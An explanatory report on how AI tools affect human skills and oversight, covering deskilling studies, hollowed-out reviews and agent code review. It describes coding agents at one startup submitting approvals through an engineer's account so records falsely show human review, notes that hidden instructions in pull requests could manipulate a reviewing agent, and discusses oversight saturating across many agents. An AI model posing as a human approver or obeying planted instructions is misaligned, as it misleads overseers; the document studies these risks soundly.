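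Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of fading skills than the colonoscopy study because the accountants had forgotten work that was once part of their job, but it is a single case with no comparison group. Their employer could not have seen the loss in their ordinary results because the system was doing the tasks they had forgotten.

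Long use can also improve people's skills. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes stopped working. During these outages, workers who had been using it still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they received it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Yao also cites research on chess players, whose ratings rose by about 11 points a year when they trained with computers. A chess computer takes the opponent's place while the player still chooses every move, so using one gives the player more practice.

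### Learning a skill with AI available

Using AI can erode experts' skills, and it may also keep beginners from acquiring them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the effect on learning with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web and read instructions. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

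Engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though news reports often call it a 17% difference. The AI group did especially badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. They also did not finish significantly faster, so on average they learned less without saving much time. The study came out of a programme run by Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial interest in this result. It covers one library and a single session, and cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice.

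Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, but their exam results were not detectably different from those of students who had practised without AI. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most or all of the harm.

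*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI helped students learn. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only some of them were allowed to use AI, and they could choose any tool. Everyone took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when no one had AI.

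Differences in time spent may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave all students the same amount of time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information. Outside an experiment, people who finish early often stop working. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students without AI spent an average of 11.4 minutes on the last task, while students with AI spent 5.9. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar decline in study time on an online mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT, for the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve. Students' later results on these problems fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, presumably because students used AI on the latter.

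The software engineers took about as long with AI as without it, so time does not explain their result. It may matter more that the AI could write the code, which was the skill they were supposed to be learning. In the essay experiment, students could hand over some of the writing and still learn the facts by reading. Contractor and Reyes also found that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it mainly as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The average might have been very different if those shares had been reversed.

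### Asking for answers or for explanations

Several of these studies found that people who asked AI to explain things learned more than people who asked it to do the task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin's engineers scored 65% or higher on the quiz if they used AI for conceptual questions, and below 40% if they had it write the code. In the essay experiment, students who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session but had no such advantage a week later.

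These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because the participants chose how to use the AI. Engineers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and might have scored well with any tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, sorts the research by what the researchers assigned at random:

| Study | What the researchers randomised | What participants chose |
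|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | No AI, ordinary AI or AI that gave hints | How to use the version they received |
| Shen and Tamkin | Whether participants could use AI | Explanations or finished code |
| Contractor and Reyes | Whether participants could use AI | Tutoring or finished writing |

Of these studies, only the one by Bastani and colleagues shows that the AI's design changed what people learned. Even in that study, some students probably used the hints passively, while others may have checked the ordinary version's solutions carefully. Fan points out that no experiment has yet randomised how much of the thinking people do for themselves, so the claim that this is what matters is well supported but still a hypothesis.

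Fan also describes an experiment that reversed the roles, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy and an AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. Their skills improved considerably. But leaving learners to do more of the thinking does not always help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received specific directions from AI were more likely to revise their work than those who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts.

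Almost all of this evidence comes from sessions lasting hours or courses lasting months. Yao, however, followed 10,419 people over eight years on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. This measure is rough, because someone who does that may simply find the problems easy. After ChatGPT's release, people with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear association among people who had also reached major contests that prohibit AI, possibly because the best programmers use AI in a way that keeps them practising.

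People have less reason to use AI as a tutor at work than at a university. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. A nurse with 40 messages to answer, in a clinic that rewards only speed, will probably ask the model for drafts and have little time to ask why it chose a particular dose.

### Where future reviewers come from

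The junior staff who used to write the clinic's replies presumably learned from the nurse's corrections, and some may have become reviewers. This training ended when the model took over their work. Like the automated plants Bainbridge described, the clinic now relies on people who learned the job before automation.

Matthew Beane described a similar problem in *Shadow Learning* (2019), a study of how surgeons learn to operate with robots. In conventional surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees help and gradually take on more of the operation. With a surgical robot, an expert can control the instruments alone from a console, so trainees often just watch. As Yao summarises the study, the approved way of learning stopped working, and some trainees developed their own. They specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and took on work near the limit of their ability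 with little supervision. Only a minority became competent this way. The robots did not operate by themselves, so trainees can lose their practice when a machine removes the expert's need for help, even if it takes over none of the expert's judgement.

Some beginners learn from AI instead. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which an employer who looked only at the average would miss. AI may have helped some of them learn faster while doing the work for others.

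Colonoscopy training raises the same concern. An editorial on the veterans' study, which Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it. The Norwegian results give this some support, because the less experienced doctors' improvement depended largely on having AI.

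Organisations may also hire fewer beginners. Fan cites two studies (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger; Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) as early evidence that companies adopting AI have reduced junior hiring. The cause is disputed, since companies that adopt AI differ from those that do not, and many technology companies were already cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 occupations in Denmark. But an average across an occupation could hide a decline among new entrants.

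Future workers' ability to check AI output depends on what junior staff do as well as how many are hired. A company could hire as many beginners as before but have them approve AI output from their first day. They would gain experience of approving it, but might never learn to do the work well enough to spot errors.

### Which lost skills matter for safety

People have always lost skills that machines made unnecessary, often without harm. If the clinic's nurses become slower at composing a polite reply, patients lose very little. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some apparent deskilling is "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort looking for polyps, for instance, may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps the AI marks. They consider reallocation unsafe when an institution does not preserve the abilities its staff need if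 the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

How much the loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often workers have to do without AI. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 50% of examinations, and now find them in 55% with AI and 44% without it. The figures are invented, but the changes are close to the gain in the veterans' study and the loss in the Polish one. Overall, these doctors will find adenomas more often than before if AI is available for more than about 55% of examinations. If it is available for 99%, the loss of unaided skill hardly affects the overall rate. Dominitz compares the question to whether drivers become too dependent on blind-spot indicators, and asks whether this matters if the technology prevents accidents.

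The total can be misleading when an interruption has severe consequences. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until the software works again, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight still has to land. An organisation therefore needs more unaided skill where people have to take over immediately, or where one fault could disable the AI in every workplace at once.

Misleading output, unlike a breakdown, can occur every day while the system appears to work normally. In the veterans' study, AI did not improve detection of serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous but look different from ordinary adenomas. In a published letter on the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors may wait for the software's markings instead of searching the bowel systematically, and so miss lesions that it does not mark. A doctor's ability to find those lesions matters in every examination,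 even if the AI never breaks down.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the study had not measured. Such differences seem the more likely explanation, since a growth of that size is hard to overlook. But an overall detection rate could rise while doctors became worse at finding the growths that matter most, so an evaluator should count different kinds of error separately.

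For a human check, the skills worth protecting are the ones people need to recognise the AI's mistakes, which are not always the ones they need to produce the work. A nurse may be able to judge a dose without being able to write the whole reply quickly, and an editor can often see that a paragraph is wrong without being the best person to write it. But the limited evidence suggests that the ability to recognise mistakes is vulnerable too. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind on finding errors in code, and the pilots in Casner's study had trouble recognising failed instruments although they could still fly by hand.

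An organisation can let even these skills fade if something else catches the mistakes more reliably. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so a developer who forgets how to assess a command may be no less safe with that check in place. Someone still has to know enough to tell whether the automated check is working. The clinic could give that job to a few specialists instead of every nurse, but they would need regular practice at working out doses themselves and occasional tests without the model.

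## When checks are removed or survive only on paper

A skilled, attentive nurse can catch a wrong dose only if the clinic still has someone read the drafts. At any time after the evaluation, managers can abolish a check, apply it to only a sample, hand it to another machine, or keep it in the records while the actual work changes.

### What managers change and why

The evaluator assumed that a pharmacist would read the clinic's replies after the nurse and catch half of the mistakes the nurse missed. If the managers abolish this second reading, twice as many mistakes get through, as in the worked example. They might understandably do so because the reading costs money every day and the pharmacist seldom finds anything. But the pharmacist may find little because few mistakes are left or because the pharmacist is missing them, and the managers can't tell which from the number found.

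Suppose they have the pharmacist read one reply in ten instead, chosen at random. The evaluator counted on someone reading every reply. The pharmacist still catches half the mistakes in the sampled replies, but that is only 5% of all the mistakes the nurses miss. Managers like sampling because it takes little of the pharmacist's time and gives them a rough idea of how often mistakes get through. The pharmacist could catch far more than 5% by reading the riskiest tenth, if someone can tell which replies those are.

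The managers might also give the job to a second AI model, which can read every reply within seconds and never gets tired. It may well do better than the pharmacist. Anthropic's automated check did better than human testers before it replaced per-action approval as Claude Code's default. But the evaluator counted on a reader whose blind spots differed from those of the model that wrote the draft.

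Finally, the clinic's rules may still require a pharmacist to approve every reply, although the pharmacist now approves replies in batches without opening most of them. Perhaps no manager decided on this, and the staff began doing it because the number of messages grew and an insurer wanted to see the approvals. The evaluator assumed that a pharmacist would read each reply. Outsiders will have trouble noticing that most replies now go unread, because the software still logs a pharmacist's approval for every one.

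### Michigan's automated fraud decisions

Michigan's unemployment agency removed human review from some of its decisions long before language models were in use. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud in benefit claims and impose penalties. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the computer decided more than 20,000 cases by itself and identified roughly 28,000 others in which staff had some involvement.

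Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar figure from the state auditor, who found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Appeals alone could overstate the error rate, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But the agency also reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, and it reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70%, according to WKAR (2017). By the time the agency was refunding $20.8 million, the state had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds, and it had only recently dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

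These percentages cover only accusations of fraud, so they do not measure what share of all claims MiDAS handled wrongly or how much real fraud it missed. But they show why a system's error rate means little until we know who acts on its output. If MiDAS had only flagged claims for staff to investigate, its false alarms would mostly have wasted investigators' time. Because it also imposed penalties, each false alarm could cost an innocent person a great deal of money.

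It is also unclear whether human involvement did much good in the other cases. If the 62,000 cases included the 20,000 that the computer had decided alone, the agency must have reversed about half or more of the rest, even if every fully automated decision was wrong. People accused of fraud had a right to appeal, but the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and said in 2017 that only trained staff now made them.

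### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Radiologists have twice adopted software to help them find breast cancer, on very different kinds of evidence. The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist. It did well in reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of selected cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women with cancers that the original screening had missed. They identified these cancers in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. They also wanted to recall more of the women without cancer, 23.9% with CAD compared with 16.9% without it.

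The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, raised what it paid for CAD readings. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). The timing suggests that the higher payment did more than the evidence to increase CAD use.

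Early results from ordinary practice were disappointing. At seven American facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adoption and 4.20 afterwards, while the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so the increase could have been due to chance.

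Lehman and colleagues had much more data, covering 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience does not explain them. The 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes did not caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers advise caution about this last result, which comes from a subgroup. They also did not randomly assign which mammograms were read with CAD.

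About a quarter of the cases in the reader study showed cancer, compared with about one in 200 in screening. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. They also cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. The facilities still had a radiologist read every mammogram, but part of the job had become sorting through the software's marks.

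The earlier trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* was more encouraging. It randomised how mammograms were read and concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. The American studies had worse results, perhaps because they observed routine use or because they compared reading with and without CAD.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, cited in the worked calculation for its saving in workload, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to one in which AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. In the AI workflow, one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports that the radiologists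 could see the score. For scores of 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after first reading the image without them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added follow-up on interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening.

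| Result | New workflow with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers and did so, but they did not show that the new workflow reduces them. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the follow-up as showing "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true only of the numbers in the table.

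Radiologists using the new workflow found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women developed interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, particularly the 23 that were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Lång and colleagues expected later screening rounds to help determine how valuable the extra detection is.

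The Swedish trial could drop so many second readings because the AI was good at choosing which ones to keep. In the interim results, only 7% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, but they contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or 85%. Among examinations with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000.

The researchers also deliberately used the tendency to miss rare targets. They expected radiologists to report cancer more readily when they knew an examination had a high score, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it had a low score. The false positive rate was the same in both groups, so the scores do not seem to have made the radiologists too suspicious overall.

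The trial is much better evidence about a changed workflow than the CAD reader studies were, because it measured what happened to women after the second readings were removed. It is still evidence about particular readers at a particular time. The 16 radiologists all worked at one hospital, most were experienced, and those with two years' experience or less could not read alone. The two-year follow-up tracked the women, not the radiologists, and Lång and colleagues warned that people might come to rely too much on the AI over time.

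Managers can also change the workflow that the trial tested. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, points out that whoever sets the threshold for a second reading also determines how much work the AI saves. Managers in a region short of radiologists could raise that threshold and save more than 44% of the work, but they would no longer know how many cancers were being missed. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, and quotes Lång as saying it is easy to start because it mainly requires adding software to existing systems. But the trial also had a rule about who could read alone, as well as staff who watched for a fall in recalls that might mean radiologists were missing cancers.

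### Meta's product risk reviews

Human reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to evaluate new features before their release to see whether they might harm users' privacy or cause other problems. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and what they had to do about them. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

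Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. MASAI used the same idea, and it could work at Meta for the same reason. That depends largely on how well Meta can tell which products are low-risk, especially when the information comes from a team that wants to launch one. The Swedish researchers tested their sorting by following women for two years. NPR's report gave no error rates for the old or new reviews, so it does not show whether the change made Meta's products more dangerous.

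### Approvals that an agent submits

Bashi AI, a London startup that makes loan analysis software, kept its check on code changes but could not say who was doing it. The company was preparing for an outside security audit and wanted to use its GitHub approval records as evidence that a second person had accepted every change. In *Who Approved This?*, its technical lead, Manji (2026), reviewed those records and the saved transcripts of coding agents.

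From October 3 to October 16, 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main codebase, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every one had passed the required automated test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account, which would appear in the record as one person approving another's work. Of these 71, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on the code.

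Manji had set up an agent to read a colleague's pull request, confirm that the tests had passed and submit the approval. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's own decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which. The number of these 71 approved changes that no person considered could therefore be anything from zero to 71. If all the approvals from the two engineers' accounts count as human, a person accepted between 73% and 100% of the changes, although the record suggests 100%.

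An approval record proves which account approved which version of the code, and when. Together with the test record, it can prove that the approved version passed its tests before the merge, but not that the account's owner made the decision or that anyone read the code. It can also omit a reviewer's conditions. One of Bashi AI's engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that a colleague fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests went into the product's code without the fix.

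The engineers did some checking before they approved code themselves, but less than an auditor might assume. One engineer described having agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to do, usually after reading "a good part" of the changed code but not every line. Someone who works this way can reject an agent's false alarm, but is less likely to notice a problem that the agent missed. Both engineers said that review helped most when they tested the code against something outside it, such as real data. One of them found a test that failed in three out of five runs, although the automated system had recorded a pass.

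Manji's study covers three people at one company, and the period with the strict rule lasted only two weeks. Manji also managed the engineers who answered the questions. The study did not compare defects, so the 71 changes may have been as good as the rest or better. It still shows how little a complete set of approvals can establish. People can produce the same kind of record without AI, as in the children's hospital where only 1% of the required double-checks were independent, but agents make it much easier to do all day. Manji notes that since September 2026 GitHub has let its own reviewing agent submit approvals that count towards a project's required number, so a company can now meet the requirement openly without a second person.

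### Should agents replace human code review?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring human approval for most code changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and often wait more than a day for a response when they submit their own. An agent can read the whole project, run the tests and propose a fix at any hour. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all the main purposes of review, which are to find defects, keep the style consistent, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing.

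Monperrus also considers it a mistake to let agents write code while still requiring people to review all of it. Reviewers will approve code that looks right and passes its tests, because studying it properly takes too much effort, and the review queue will grow as agents write more. The company will then work more slowly and have only the appearance of a check. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when it is uncertain. The proposal is less sweeping than the paper's title, because people would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

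There is good evidence that human review is often weak. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. But a company deciding whether to drop human review needs to know whether an agent would catch more of the same defects, and what people would catch after the agent had finished. Monperrus presents no experiment that tests this. Much of Monperrus's evidence about what agents can do comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that have already been reported, while a reviewer has to notice unreported ones. Agents are now considerably better than those in Monperrus's figures, which helps the argument, but better repair results don't measure how well agents notice unreported problems.

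An agent that reviews another agent's code may also share its blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this and suggests using several different models. This should help, but earlier studies found that different models often make the same mistakes. Monperrus also accepts that hidden instructions in a pull request could manipulate the reviewing agent, and that no complete defence exists. A human reviewer might miss such instructions but would be unlikely to follow them.

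*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) seems at first to provide evidence against replacing people. Among pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9% when only agents had commented, compared with 68.4% and 21.6% when only people had. In 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests with comments only from agents, most comments did not concern a serious problem.

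These results don't show that the agents reviewed badly. A low merge rate can be a sign of careful work, because a good reviewer may lead a project to reject more changes. People may also have ignored pull requests they had no interest in merging, leaving only the agents' automatic comments. Chowdhury and Ferdous did not rate the agents' comments on merged pull requests, so they cannot show that unhelpful comments led projects to abandon the others. To test Monperrus's proposal, researchers would need to randomly assign changes to human or agent review and count the defects that each missed.

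Reviewers also do more than find defects. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers seldom found deep bugs but helped to spread knowledge and make the code easier to maintain. If that is right, a company that ends human review loses little protection against bugs, but it gives up one way its developers learn how the product works. Monperrus argues that an agent can write a clear explanation of every change, which may be better than a hurried colleague's comment. He recommends mentoring and pair programming to replace the conversations that reviews prompt.

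That might be enough for people who use it. But a conscientious reviewer had to understand the code before approving it, whereas nobody has to read an explanation. The loss of understanding would show slowly. The online shop's payment page would work just as well the week after its developers stopped reviewing code, but if it failed a year later in a way the agents could not fix, there might be nobody left who understood it. This loss is plausible and consistent with what happened to the accountants who lost their automated system, but researchers have not yet measured it for code review.

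Review also makes someone responsible. The person who approves a change can be asked why, and knowing this may make them more careful. Monperrus thinks that ethical questions belong in the planning of a product and in monitoring after its release. That seems reasonable for a small bug fix, but harder to accept for a change that affects what data a company collects about its users, because the developers who planned the product may never have considered such a change.

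A reviewer can take responsibility for a change only after having a real chance to judge it. Manji's name was on all 71 approvals at Bashi AI, but that does not show that Manji decided anything. Removing such an approval may be safer than keeping it, because managers who trust the record will think a person is already reading the code and answering for it. If they know that no person is reading it, they have a reason to test the agent that does and to decide who will answer for what it misses.

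## How more output and harder cases change the reviewer's job

Reviewers' jobs can change even if a company keeps every check it had at the time of the evaluation. AI lets people produce more, so reviewers have more to check. It often handles the easy cases, which leaves people with the hard ones. Some of the checking also moves to people who did not do it before, such as a manager who has to fix a colleague's AI-written report.

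### Ten reviewers and three times as many items

Suppose the online shop has ten engineers who each spend six hours a day reviewing pull requests. Together they have 3,600 minutes. If 120 pull requests arrive each day, the engineers can spend 30 minutes on each, but that falls to 10 minutes if coding agents raise the number to 360.

The shop can hire 20 more reviewers, let a queue build up, review a random third of the pull requests and merge the rest unread, or have its reviewers skim everything. The table assumes that one pull request in ten contains a serious fault, and that a 30-minute review catches 80% of faults and a 10-minute review catches 50%. All of these numbers are invented.

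| Choice | Minutes per review | Detection rate | Faults merged per day | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 30 | 80% | 2.4 | None |
| Hire 20 reviewers | 30 | 80% | 7.2 | None |
| Queue | 30 | 80% | 2.4 | Grows by two working days every day |
| Review a random third | 30 | 27% | 26.4 | None |
| Skim everything | 10 | 50% | 18 | None |

If the shop hires more reviewers, they catch the same share of faults, but three times as many faults reach customers because the shop merges three times as much code. If it queues the extra pull requests instead, the number of faults reaching customers stays low, but only because two-thirds of the new code is held back. After ten working days, 2,400 pull requests are waiting, enough to occupy the reviewers for another 20 days. Few companies would accept this for long, and reviewers who can see the queue growing will be tempted to skim.

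Skimming everything catches more faults than reading a random third properly, as long as reviewers find at least 27% of the faults when they have 10 minutes. Reading the riskiest third properly would catch even more if that third contained more than 62.5% of the faults. The shop can't choose sensibly without knowing what share of faults its reviewers catch in 10 minutes, and a trial that gave them 30 minutes would not measure that.

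Work piles up well before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one reviewer handles items that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 30 minutes, the average wait is 2 hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 9.5 hours at 95%. So 19% more items make the wait nearly five times as long.

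Some checks cannot wait. If one supervisor watches 20 agents, and each does something questionable every ten minutes, the supervisor has 120 actions to review each hour and, at two minutes each, time for 30. The agents will have finished most of the other 90 before anyone looks, unless they have to stop and wait for review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of interacting agents can fail.

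### When only the hard cases remain

IKEA introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2021. By summer 2026, the bot was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it, according to Trattner's opinion piece *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (2026). IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them to sell interior design by video and handle the hard cases. The example shows how the mix of work can change, but not whether customers got better answers.

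The clinic could do something similar by letting its model answer routine messages on its own and send only complicated ones to a nurse. Suppose 80% of messages are routine, and a nurse needs two minutes to check a routine draft and six to check a complicated one. Before the change, a nurse needed 280 minutes to check 100 mixed drafts a day. If managers keep the target at 100 drafts, all of them complicated, the nurse now needs 600 minutes, although the workload looks the same in the clinic's records.

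The detection rate can also fall without any nurse becoming less careful. Suppose 2% of routine drafts and 10% of complicated ones contain a mistake, and nurses catch 90% of the routine mistakes and 50% of the complicated ones. In a mix of 800 routine and 200 complicated drafts, they catch 24.4 of 36 mistakes, or 68%. Once they see only the complicated drafts, they catch 50%. An evaluator who compared these two figures might blame habituation or deskilling for a drop caused entirely by the change in cases.

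If nobody checks the routine replies and the model still makes mistakes in 2% of them, the number of mistakes that reach patients rises from 11.6 to 26 per 1,000 messages. But if the model makes mistakes in less than 0.2% of routine replies, fewer routine mistakes reach patients than when nurses checked every draft.

The change may even improve the remaining check. For every 1,000 messages, the nurses save 1,600 minutes on routine drafts. If the clinic lets them spend that time on the complicated drafts, each one gets 14 minutes instead of six. Mistakes are also more common among the complicated drafts than in the old mixture, which should make nurses more willing to report one. The MASAI trial similarly reserved second readings for the mammograms with the highest risk scores. The benefit disappears if managers use the saved time to cut staff.

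Safety then depends on how well the model sorts the messages. A patient who asks for a repeat prescription might mention chest pain in the last line. If the model classifies the message as routine, no nurse will see it, even if the nurses have time to read it.

### Experienced programmers after Copilot

A few experts can end up doing most of the checking. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects after GitHub gave selected users an early version of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. This version was much simpler than today's coding agents. It suggested code, and the developer decided whether to use it.

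The researchers could not see who used Copilot, but they knew that it officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared 1,660 projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C. All the projects belonged to Microsoft, whose staff were among the most likely to have access. They also followed 1,699 contributors. They compared the change in activity from the year before Copilot's release to the year after among users of the supported languages with the change among the others.

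Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise. Contributors also made 2.4% more changes to pull requests they had already submitted, even after Xu and colleagues accounted for the larger number of pull requests. The researchers take this as a sign that the code needed more rework.

The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved changes to the code) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The researchers conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code, which the experts then had to review.

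Reviewing probably accounts for only part of the experts' decline in coding. Xu and colleagues estimate that each expert reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Unless one review takes as long as about 16 commits, something else must have changed too. For example, the experts may have saved their work in fewer, larger steps. The evidence for the increase in reviews is also fairly weak, because the main comparison between experts and other contributors was significant only at the 10% level. Contributors may have made more follow-up changes because their first attempts were worse, or because Copilot made revisions easier.

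Xu and colleagues also cite a contrasting study by Hoffmann and others, in which developers with access to Copilot put more of their effort into coding and less into managing projects. Xu and colleagues' own study is therefore better evidence that review work can shift between people than that AI always shifts it to experts.

Outsiders can also add to reviewers' work. The open-source project cURL used to pay people who reported security flaws in its software. It ended the programme in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time without leading to useful findings. This was a way to reduce the number of items that arrive, an option the shop's table leaves out. However, some people who would have found real flaws may no longer look for them.

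### Reviewing the work of newer coding agents

The evidence from 2025 does not show that agents generally write worse code than people, which would make a larger volume of it especially hard to review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects reversed 11.5% of the changes written by people within 90 days of merging them, compared with 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

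Agents' pull requests were also less likely than people's to contain code patterns associated with security flaws (2.9% versus 4.6%). But developers choose which tasks to give to agents and may keep the hardest for themselves.

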